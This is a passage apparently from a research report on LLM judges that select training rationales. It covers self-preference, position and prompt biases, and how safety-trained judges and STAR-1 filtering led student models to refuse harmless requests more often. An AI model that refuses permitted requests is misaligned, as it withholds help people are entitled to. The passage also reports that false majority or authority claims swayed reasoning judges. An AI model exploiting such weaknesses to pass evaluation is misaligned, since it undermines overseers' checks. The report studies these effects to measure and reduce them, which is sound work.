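The unjustified rate also doesn't distinguish between two reasons a judge may favour a wrong solution. The solution may resemble the judge's own writing, or the judge may make the same mistake again when it evaluates the solution. In the second case, the judge would approve the mistake whoever wrote it. A developer could separate the two by having the judge compare the correct solution with another model's solution that contains the same mistake. In either case, if one model both writes and judges the rationales,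 many of its mistakes will probably pass the filter.

The mathematics answers in this experiment were step-by-step solutions, so these results are directly relevant to rationales. Most other measurements of self-preference, including those by Wataoka and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues, come from chat answers.

### Recognising one's own text or finding it predictable

One of the two main explanations for self-preference is that a model recognises its own text and favours it. Chen, Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred it. This correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference, because a third factor could produce both.

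The second explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable, and a model finds its own text more predictable than most. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*. For a text r of n tokens written in answer to x, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₍<t₎))

where p is the probability that the judge gives to each token after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the judge was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

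Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity to measure how much more predictable one chat answer was than the other, then compared the judges' choices with people's at each level of difference. Four of the six older open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, these four favoured their own answers about as much as other models' answers, which would not happen if their bias came only from recognising their own answers. However, Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, and predictable answers may differ from others in further ways that affect a judge.

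*Beyond the Surface* used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite two models' chat answers in the same "attractive" style, leaving their meaning largely intact. Llama-3.1-8B gave itself a share of wins 18.7 points above the reference verdict before the rewriting and 7.2 points above it afterwards. For Llama-3.1-70B, the excess fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points. Much of the preference therefore came from wording. This fits either explanation, since rewriting should make a model's text both harder for it to recognise and less predictable to it.

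If a judge favours its own rationales because it recognises them, using different models for writing and judging may be enough. If it favours them because it finds them predictable, it will also favour other models that write as it does, and it may mark down a human expert's rationale for being unusual. A developer can test for this second cause by measuring each rationale's perplexity under the judge and checking whether the judge approves correct rationales more often when their perplexity is low.

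### Self-preference in newer models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference in 20 models, using answers to 100 chat requests. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. Its self-preference score is

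β = ρ − ρ₀

Here ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs of equally good answers by two other models, with one answer in each pair designated in advance as the target. It is the share of these pairs in which the judge chose the target in both orders.

| Judge | Chose own answer in both orders (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Self-preference (β) |
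|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the preference for each model rather than assume that a judge favours its own answers.

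The baseline cannot fully remove general preferences for a style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say that it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so the baseline mostly reflects how often the judge makes the same choice when the order changes. A judge that favours bulleted lists and also writes them will still have a positive score. The score therefore fits the broad definition of self-preference, which includes a preference for text similar to the model's own, but it does not show that a model recognises its own answers.

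The result also depends on the two models that decided which answers were equally good. If they overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, for example, Claude would seem to undervalue its own answers even when it judged them correctly. The two models' scores for the same answers correlated at 0.66. In a check on 1,000 answers chosen because they were hard to separate, the models' classification of pairs as equal or unequal matched that of three human experts in 79.8% of cases.

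The baselines also show that presentation order strongly affected the judges' choices. A judge that never changed its choice with the order would have a baseline of about 0.5. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.105, which implies that only about a fifth of its choices stayed the same when the order was swapped. The pairs were nearly equal in quality, where order should matter most, and the judges could answer only with a single letter. But a developer choosing between two correct rationales faces much the same situation, and a judge that sees each pair only once may be selecting largely by position.

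### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Reasoning helps a judge most when the answer can be checked. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested their judges with and without step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. They also tested *distilled* reasoning models, which are versions of similar models trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces. The table gives the unjustified rate in mathematics for each setting.

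| Model family | Immediate verdict | Step-by-step reasoning | Distilled reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama 70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

The first two columns are the fairer comparison because the same model judged the same answers. The distilled models judged their own solutions and may have made mistakes on different problems. The benefit was smaller on knowledge questions, where long reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Llama 8B's rate fell only from 48.1% to 41.2% with step-by-step reasoning.

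Reasoning models showed no consistent benefit on chat answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Qwen2.5-32B exceeded the reference verdict on its own answers by 2.6 points, while two reasoning models built from the same base model exceeded it by 4.8 and 0.6 points.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar contrast for other biases. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller reasoning model with three models without extended reasoning. In one set of preference pairs, falsely telling DeepSeek-R1 that most people favoured the worse answer lowered its accuracy from 73% to 37%. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, fell only from 76% to 65%. Without this message, DeepSeek-R1 chose the better answer 85% of the time when it came last and 60% when it came first. On mathematics questions with ten options, the same kind of false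 claim about majority opinion lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 92% to 82%, and moving the correct option made almost no difference.

Even on factual questions, an authoritative-sounding statement in support of a wrong option lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, from 91% to 78% in chemistry and from 69% to 52% in history. In one chemistry case, the model reached the right judgement early in its trace, then switched to the cited claim. A rationale that cites an invented textbook could mislead a reasoning judge in the same way.

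Wang and colleagues suspected that reasoning models favour the last answer because conclusions follow long deliberation in their training data. They tested this by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, and DeepSeek's models chose the later answer more often. Such phrases are common in reasoning traces, where they might also make a rationale look better considered than it is. The experiment didn't test this, because the phrase was between the answers and not inside one. A developer could test it by removing the phrases from a sample of traces and having the judge score both versions.

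### How instructions and examples change a judge's leniency

Some preferences come from the way a developer sets up the judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judges used verified correct answers to decide whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered each of 600 very difficult questions correctly. In this reference-based grading, they did not check the reasoning behind the answers.

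The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, though this figure may be inflated because most items were scored against the judges' own majority verdict. The kinds of errors varied much more than accuracy did. With a brief prompt, 81.3% of errors were wrong answers that a judge accepted, compared with 52.4% with a long prompt containing detailed rules and examples. On the 124 questions where the judges nearly all agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra erred only by rejecting correct ones. Using low instead of medium reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

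Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that something close to self-preference may explain Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency, since it was grading another Gemini model's work. But it could just as well be lenient towards all models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require answers from a second writer model.

Worked examples in the prompt can also change how lenient a judge is. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied a Llama-3.1-8B judge that reads a question about a video, a correct answer and a model's answer, and decides whether to accept the model's answer without seeing the video. The judge's prompt contained four worked examples, each with a verdict. The researchers varied how many of these verdicts were acceptances while keeping the answers under review the same. They compared the judge's decisions with those of human annotators on 200 items from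 each of two datasets.

| Acceptances among the four examples | Judge's approval rate, first dataset (humans: 56.5%) | Judge's approval rate, second dataset (humans: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 (first set of examples) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 (second set of examples) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

When shown three examples of acceptance, the judge had approval rates 29.5 and 19.5 points higher than the human annotators'. Its rates stayed within 1.5 points of theirs when the three examples were rejections. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to language models' existing lean towards accepting, which examples of rejection first have to cancel. Their figures fit this explanation poorly, because with balanced examples the judge approved about as many answers as the annotators did.

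Only one set of examples had three acceptances, and it also contained a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Prompts with a single example give some independent support. The video model's measured accuracy averaged 5.1 and 7.4 points higher when that example was an acceptance than when it was a rejection. The answers were short and the judge was small, so the effect on a strong judge reading long rationales could be quite different. Balancing the examples takes almost no effort, though, and a developer can rerun the judge with several sets to see how much its approval rate changes.

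A judge can approve answers at about the same rate as people and still misjudge many of them. With one of the balanced sets, the judge's approval rate on the first dataset was within one percentage point of the human rate. Yet it disagreed with the annotators on 82 of the 200 items, accepting 40 answers they had rejected and rejecting 42 they had accepted.

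## How a judge's safety training affects what it approves

A judge's leniency can also come from its training. Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests and warn users about risks, and people then use the same models as judges. A judge with this training might approve a rationale that declines a question, or one full of warnings, when an expert would want a direct answer.

Safety training usually starts with people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a *preference model* learns to predict which they will choose, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. The chatbot can therefore pick up habits that people rewarded at the start. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic, which had asked crowdworkers to choose the more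 harmless of two replies. Because a stock reply such as "I can't answer that" does no harm, the workers probably favoured it, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions.

A model that writes refusals may also prefer them as a judge, for two reasons. First, it may have learned that a good reply to a sensitive question is a refusal on moral grounds. Second, refusals may also be predictable to it because they use stock phrases, and some judges favour predictable text. If predictability is the reason, the judge should be lenient towards every kind of stock refusal, including non-moral ones such as "I don't have access to real-time data".

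### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared how LLM judges and people rate refusals. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and say which answer they prefer. Pasch used the 49,938 answer pairs from single-question conversations and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge them too.

A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers sorted the answers into five kinds with 88% accuracy. In an *ethical refusal*, the model declines because the request may be harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a *technical refusal*, it declines because it lacks some ability or information. In an ethical or technical *disclaimer*, it states the same kind of reservation but still answers at least part of the question. The rest are ordinary answers. The table gives the percentage of wins, losses and ties for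 each kind.

| Kind of answer | Number | Users (win / loss / tie) | GPT-4o (win / loss / tie) | Llama 3 70B (win / loss / tie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87,054 | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
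| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30 / 39 / 31 | 43 / 48 / 9 | 44 / 53 / 3 |

Ethical refusals won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. Part of the gap arises because the judges declared far fewer ties, which raised the win rates of every kind of answer. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won 14% of the time with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. Technical refusals won 26%, 31% and 27% on the same basis, so the judges were much closer to users on those.

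Pasch also used regressions to estimate how many percentage points each kind of answer adds to or subtracts from the chance of winning, compared with an ordinary answer. The regressions control for the length of both answers and their similarity to the question.

| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −32.2 | −11.5 | −23.2 |
| Technical refusal | −20.0 | −19.8 | −29.4 |
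| Ethical disclaimer | −6.3 | −4.9 | −10.6 |
| Technical disclaimer | −9.0 | −5.6 | −12.4 |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while the two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama, penalised technical refusals more. An ethical refusal raised the chance of losing by 26.9 percentage points when users judged, but by only 16.1 when Llama did and 6.4 when GPT-4o did. Llama appears to penalise technical refusals more than users did, but this may only be because it declared fewer ties, since the difference almost disappears when ties are excluded.

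The contrast between technical and moral refusals counts against predictability as the main cause, because both kinds use stock phrases. It fits Pasch's explanation that safety training taught the judges to value refusals made on moral grounds, but Pasch did not observe that training. A direct test would have two versions of one model, with and without safety training, judge the same answers.

Rationales usually answer the question, so the results for disclaimers matter more for most of them. Neither judge was clearly more favourable than users to answers with an ethical disclaimer, and Llama was slightly less favourable. The leniency therefore applied to declining on moral grounds, with no sign that it extended to caution in general. The invented judge's preference for hedged rationales does not follow from these results.

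Pasch's comparison is also limited to chat answers, and a judge that reads a long argument with a rubric may behave differently. Both judges date from 2024. Newer models still produce many of the ethical refusals that these judges favoured, as most of the models studied in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gave ethical reasons for refusing. But this doesn't show how a current judge would rate such refusals.

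Users' preferences are also a poor measure of whether a refusal was right. Someone who asks for help with a crime will probably dislike being refused, but a judge would be right to prefer the refusal. Pasch calls the gap a "moderation bias" but takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right. To test whether the judges were biased in the sense used here, someone would have to decide which requests deserved an answer, then check whether the judges favoured refusals of those requests.

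### Passing on values deliberately

In *intended transfer*, developers want a student to acquire a model's caution, so they write down principles and have a model apply them when it writes or filters the training text. In *unintended transfer*, the student acquires a preference the developers didn't ask for, such as a judge's bias toward refusals in a dataset about tax law. (Political and social values can also transfer this way; a later section covers them.) A single dataset can involve both, because the model that applies a written principle also has to interpret it, and its own preferences can affect how it does so.

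Constitutional AI is an early method of intended transfer. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful and wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. The first stage produced texts for supervised fine-tuning:

1. The model answered a request designed to draw out harmful behaviour. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommended an app.
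2. The model criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle. Here it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrote the answer to remove the fault, and now advised against the hacking.
4. It repeated the criticism and revision with other principles, for four revisions in all.

The researchers did this for 182,831 requests and fine-tuned a model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of the student's answers according to a principle. Its choices were used to train a preference model, which guided reinforcement learning. People supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, but none for harmlessness.

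Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains its objections, and report that their final models were almost never evasive, unlike predecessors trained on crowdworkers' choices. Training on a model's judgements therefore need not make a student evasive. However, when trained for too long, some models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful requests. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help.

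When the judge reasoned before choosing, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 100%, and students trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the students' behaviour better and more robust. Bai and colleagues assessed several of these effects by reading examples, so the sizes of those effects are unknown.

### Teaching a student to reason about the rules

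In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training answers, but the student does not see the principles themselves. The method that OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes puts them into the rationales. OpenAI used it to train its o-series reasoning models, and it works as follows:

1. A reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data, receives a request x and the safety rules s for that kind of request.
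2. It writes a rationale r that refers to the rules, and an answer y. In the notation used earlier, it draws both from p(r, y | x, s).
3. A judge model that can also see the rules scores the result, and OpenAI discards the low-scoring examples.
4. OpenAI removes the rules from the input and fine-tunes the model on x, r and y. The student has to produce the rationale without seeing the rules, so it learns both their content and how to apply them.
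5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge supplying rewards.

No person writes or labels the rationales. OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained this way, resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. So a judge can select safety rationales without the student becoming more cautious overall. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety data, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the judge's filtering.

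A judge's criterion can favour refusals even if the judge applies it perfectly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter in deliberative alignment as removing unsafe answers. A needless refusal is safe, so a filter that removes only unsafe answers will keep it. Switching to another judge would not correct this, because the fault is in the developer's criterion.

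For GPT-5, OpenAI changed both the instructions for writing the fine-tuning data and the reward used in reinforcement learning. The new reward for an answer is

reward = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s now stands for its safety, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe answer earns nothing, and a bare refusal earns little because its helpfulness is low. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative can score well.

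Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two otherwise matched models with about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, while safety stayed about the same. Safety improved on requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. This is good evidence that what a developer rewards changes how a model refuses. The test does not isolate the effect of selecting rationales, because the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement learning changed together.

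Students may also learn only part of the safety behaviour that the rationales are meant to teach. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six student models on filtered safety rationales from seven writer models. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, and more capable writers did not always produce safer students. Many of the requests that produced an unsafe answer on one attempt produced safe answers on more than half of eight attempts. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the student would have written before the training. A student's caution therefore depends partly on how it behaved before it was trained on the selected rationales.

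### STAR-1: from 40,961 requests to 1,000 rationales

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied deliberative alignment to a public dataset and documented the judge's instructions in full. (The dataset is unrelated to STaR.) They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as violence and privacy, each with its own written policy. DeepSeek-R1 then read each request with the relevant policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. Its instructions were to quote the relevant rules and decide whether to refuse, answer safely or comply.

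In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live in order to threaten them. In its reasoning trace, the model identifies the harassment policy, notes that the policy's first rule requires a refusal, considers whether to offer anything else, and decides to decline firmly.

GPT-4o scored every trace and answer from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

- *Safety*: the text is helpful, honest and harmless.
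- *Relevance*: it uses only the policy rules that apply, and states their content instead of just naming the policy.
- *Reasoning*: the trace is logical, coherent and consistent with the answer.

Only 2,368 examples, or 5.8%, received full marks on all three. The researchers then balanced the set by removing examples one at a time, starting with those whose source and category were both over-represented, until 1,000 were left.

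They fine-tuned five models on these examples. The table shows the average share of safe answers on four benchmarks of harmful requests and the average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks, both in per cent.

| Student | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
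| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Safety scores rose by an average of 40 percentage points and reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1. The safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score close to 100%. It would fail the reasoning questions, but a model that refused only requests that sound dangerous, including harmless ones, could still score well on both.

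The rationales themselves contributed to the students' safety scores. When Wang, Tu and colleagues trained the three smallest students on the answers alone, their scores averaged 18.5 points lower than with the rationales. The drop was 36.2 points for the 1.5B model but only 5.1 for the 8B model.

### Does the filtering experiment isolate the judge's effect?

The researchers measured the benefit of GPT-4o's scores by training two students on 1,000 examples with an average score of 7.7 and comparing them with students trained on the top-scoring set. They also used 1,000 random examples from SafeChain, an earlier dataset of safety rationales.

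| Training data | Safety, 1.5B | Reasoning, 1.5B | Safety, 7B | Reasoning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, random | 66.1 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| STAR-1, average score 7.7 | 76.0 | 41.6 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, full marks | 90.3 | 43.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

Training on the examples that GPT-4o gave full marks raised safety by an average of 11.9 points over training on the lower-scoring set, and made little difference to reasoning. GPT-4o's scores therefore measured something that helps a student model answer harmful requests safely. That could simply be quality, since the lower-scoring examples may include unsafe answers, misquoted policies and confused arguments, which any competent judge would have marked down.

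The experiment could not isolate the effect of GPT-4o's own preferences because it had no set chosen from the same 40,961 examples by a different judge or by people. It also lacked a random set, which was needed to show how much any selection helps. The results do not include how often students trained on the lower-scoring set refused harmless requests.

In the judge's instructions, the scale for the safety criterion mentions helpfulness once, but all its grades describe degrees of harm. None of the three criteria penalizes needless refusals, and the relevance criterion rewards rationales that discuss the safety policy in detail. If the student models then reason about policy too readily, the cause may be these instructions rather than GPT-4o's safety training.

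### Refusals of harmless requests

Training on STAR-1 made student models refuse more harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill time at an airport. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the 7B model refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest questions before training on STAR-1 and 36.4% after.

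The effect was much smaller in larger models. *STAR-S* (2026) reports a rise from 10.4% to 14.4% on XSTest for the 14B model. According to *R1-ACT* (2025), students trained on STAR-1 answered 34% of harmless requests at the smallest size, 66.8% at 7B and 88% at 14B. Students trained on SafeChain answered about 99% at every size but were much less safe on harmful requests. The two datasets differ in their requests as well as their rationales, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the extra refusals either.

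One cause is that STAR-1 contains only harmful requests. A student model trained on refusals for nearly every sensitive subject, with no harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, has little chance to learn the difference, even if the judge is perfect.

Wang, Tu and colleagues' remedy supports this explanation. GPT-4o rewrote the 1,000 harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording, for instance turning a question about breaking into a house into one about a locked spreadsheet. DeepSeek-R1 answered them, and GPT-4o scored the responses under new instructions to give refusals the lowest mark for compliance. It gave 915 responses full marks. Adding these examples to STAR-1 raised two students' average score for answering harmless XSTest questions from 68.9% to 78.1%. This score counts a partial refusal as half an answer. The students' average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

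GPT-4o was the judge for both sets, so the improvement did not require a judge with different training. But the researchers changed both the requests and the instructions, and either change could have caused the improvement. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also instructs a judge to count refusals against the student. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5-mini grades answers to harmless requests on a scale from 1 (no refusal) to 5 (a refusal that blocks even safe related requests, moralises or ends the conversation).

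### Would another judge have made the students less cautious?

There is direct evidence that two judge models from 2024 rated ethical refusals in chat more favourably than users did, and that student models trained on one set of judge-selected safety rationales refused more harmless requests. The judge's leniency towards refusals may have caused the extra refusals, but this is an inference, because the harmful requests, the policies that DeepSeek-R1 followed and the scoring instructions could each have caused them instead. The inference is even weaker for rationales in mathematics or chemistry, where few questions give a model any reason to refuse.

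An experiment could test whether a judge's safety training makes students trained on its selections refuse more often. For each of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as drug doses or computer security, a writer model would produce one rationale that answers and one that declines, of similar length and quality. Two versions of the same judge, with and without safety training, would select from this pool under identical instructions, and a third set would be chosen at random. If students trained on the safety-trained judge's selection refused more often than students trained on the other two sets, the judge's safety training would be the likely cause. The section "Turning scores into a training set" covers how a difference in approval rates changes the mix of a dataset.

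A developer can get some evidence of a judge's bias without training any student models, by comparing how often the judge approves rationales that answer the question with how often it approves rationales that don't. This is difficult because someone has to decide which questions should be answered. Chatbot users can't decide that for questions about drug doses, and another safety-trained model may share the judge's preference, so people who know the subject need to do it.

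## Checking the judge against human experts

Experts can catch mistakes that a judge model misses. They may have knowledge the model lacks, they have a sense of which errors matter, and they tend to make different mistakes. But experts often disagree with one another. They also usually check only a sample of the judge's verdicts, so the check's usefulness depends heavily on how the developer draws that sample and what the developer calculates from it.

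### What experts add

A fluent rationale can be wrong because of a single fact, and a judge that doesn't know that fact has no reason to reject it. In one case from *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a 62-year-old man who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops a fever and a cough, and an X-ray shows a new shadow on one lung. Llama-3.3-70B correctly reasoned that he had caught pneumonia in hospital, but then named *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause. According to the medical experts, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause when such a pneumonia starts early in a patient who is not on a ventilator.

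Experts and judge models also weigh errors differently. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026), medical experts and judge models marked short answers to exam questions against the official answer. A physician then reviewed 71 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 14 of these cases, the answer contained the expected content plus an error. The experts rejected all 14, while the judges tended to accept an answer if it contained the expected content. The experts also rejected 12 of the 14 answers that used non-existent medical terms, such as hybrids of Polish and Latin.

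The judges could also be too strict. Another 20 answers didn't match the official answer but were based on reasonable readings of the question, and the experts accepted 19 of them. For rationales, the errors in extra content are more worrying, because the answer is only a small part of a long rationale and the student model is trained on all of it.

Experts can write marking schemes that reflect what they consider important. The physicians' scheme in *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of second opinions on difficult medical cases, gives 0 out of 3 for accuracy to any final report that contains an invented, clinically important fact. A diagnosis or treatment plan based on that fact can score at most 1, however coherent the argument is.

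An expert's mistakes are also less likely to coincide with the writer model's. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, call it *shared ignorance* when a judge misses an error because it has the same knowledge gap as the model that wrote the text. They cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. Adding judges may not expose such errors, and the seven judges in Lasik and colleagues' cases were unanimous.

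### Cost, fatigue and unreliable experts

In a study by Zhou, Xie and colleagues, experts took about 62 hours on average to score a model's rationales for 500 questions, or roughly seven minutes per rationale. A judge model took about five hours. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) paid their medical experts $40 an hour in *From Scores to Steps*. At that rate, 62 hours would cost about $2,500.

People who have been checking steps for hours also get tired and are more likely to skim, which is hard to detect from the labels alone. It helps to give every expert some of the same answers, as Lasik and colleagues did by including the same 15 control answers in each expert's set of 200. One of the six experts judged these differently from the others, so they discarded that person's work, which removed 184 of the 1,200 labels. They removed another 167 because the experts considered the questions invalid.

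### Comparing labels by the models they train

Agreement with experts matters to a developer mainly because it should lead to a better trained model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this directly by training on labels from different sources. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained process reward models, which mark the steps of a solution as right or wrong. They used three sets of step labels:

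- *Human labels* came from PRM800K, a public dataset in which recruited annotators had marked the steps of solutions to mathematics problems.
- *Judge labels* came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked every step of 860,000 solutions.
- *Completion labels* covered the same 860,000 solutions. A model continued each solution several times from each step, and the label depended on whether the continuations reached the right final answer.

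They tested the trained models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves every solution scores zero. They also ran a best-of-8 test, in which another model writes eight solutions to a problem and the process reward model picks one, which is graded only on its final answer. The ProcessBench figures below are averages over its four sets of problems.

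| Source of labels | Samples | First error found in flawed solutions | Sound solutions approved | F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 42% | 90% | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 31% | 97% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 31% | 65% | 40.1 | 65.9% |

On ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels performed best, with less than a third as many training samples. The model trained on judge labels approved nearly all the sound solutions but missed the first error in more than two-thirds of the flawed ones. It may have learned this leniency from the judge, if the judge had marked many wrong steps as correct.

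The human and judge labels are hard to compare cleanly, because the human labels covered different solutions and drew only on problems from one benchmark, MATH. The choice of problems seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since human labels also did better on two sets of harder olympiad-level problems, with F1 scores of 50.7 and 44.3 against 39.4 and 36.1 for judge labels. The comparison between judge and completion labels is better controlled, because both used the same solutions. Completion labels did best on school-level problems, with an F1 of 74.0, but fell below 20 on the olympiad-level sets. A label based on later success can be wrong in either direction, since a model may recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

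The order reversed on best-of-8, but the scores there span only one percentage point. All three models also did worse than simply taking the most common of the eight answers, which gave 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that solutions often reach the right answer through flawed steps, and that a process reward model which tolerates those steps gets credit for choosing them. ProcessBench is therefore the more relevant test for someone selecting rationales. (They also tried keeping only the solutions on which the judge and the completions agreed about the location of the error, which the section "Reducing the bias" covers.)

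Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct dates from 2024, and current models are far better at mathematics, so the ten-point advantage of human labels may have shrunk or disappeared in mathematics. It is harder to tell whether the advantage has shrunk in fields where nobody can check an answer mechanically.

### Agreement with experts in medicine

Medicine is one such field, and researchers have often compared judges with experts there. In one comparison, giving the judge an expert's explanation made a very large difference. The comparison used MedThink-Bench, Zhou, Xie and colleagues' benchmark of 500 difficult questions, for which ten medical experts agreed on step-by-step explanations. Twelve models answered the questions, and both experts and a judge scored their rationales from 0 to 1.

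| Scorer | Range of the twelve models' average scores | Correlation with the experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.45–0.76 | |
| Judge with the experts' steps | 0.48–0.77 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Judge without them | 0.82–0.91 | 0.01–0.27 |

Without the experts' steps, the judge gave high scores to nearly everything, and its scores were almost no help in predicting which rationales the experts preferred. The difference may be partly due to the two versions of the judge having different tasks. A judge with the steps can count how many a rationale contains (the rationale about the stroke patient scored two out of three), while a judge without them has to decide what a good rationale includes.

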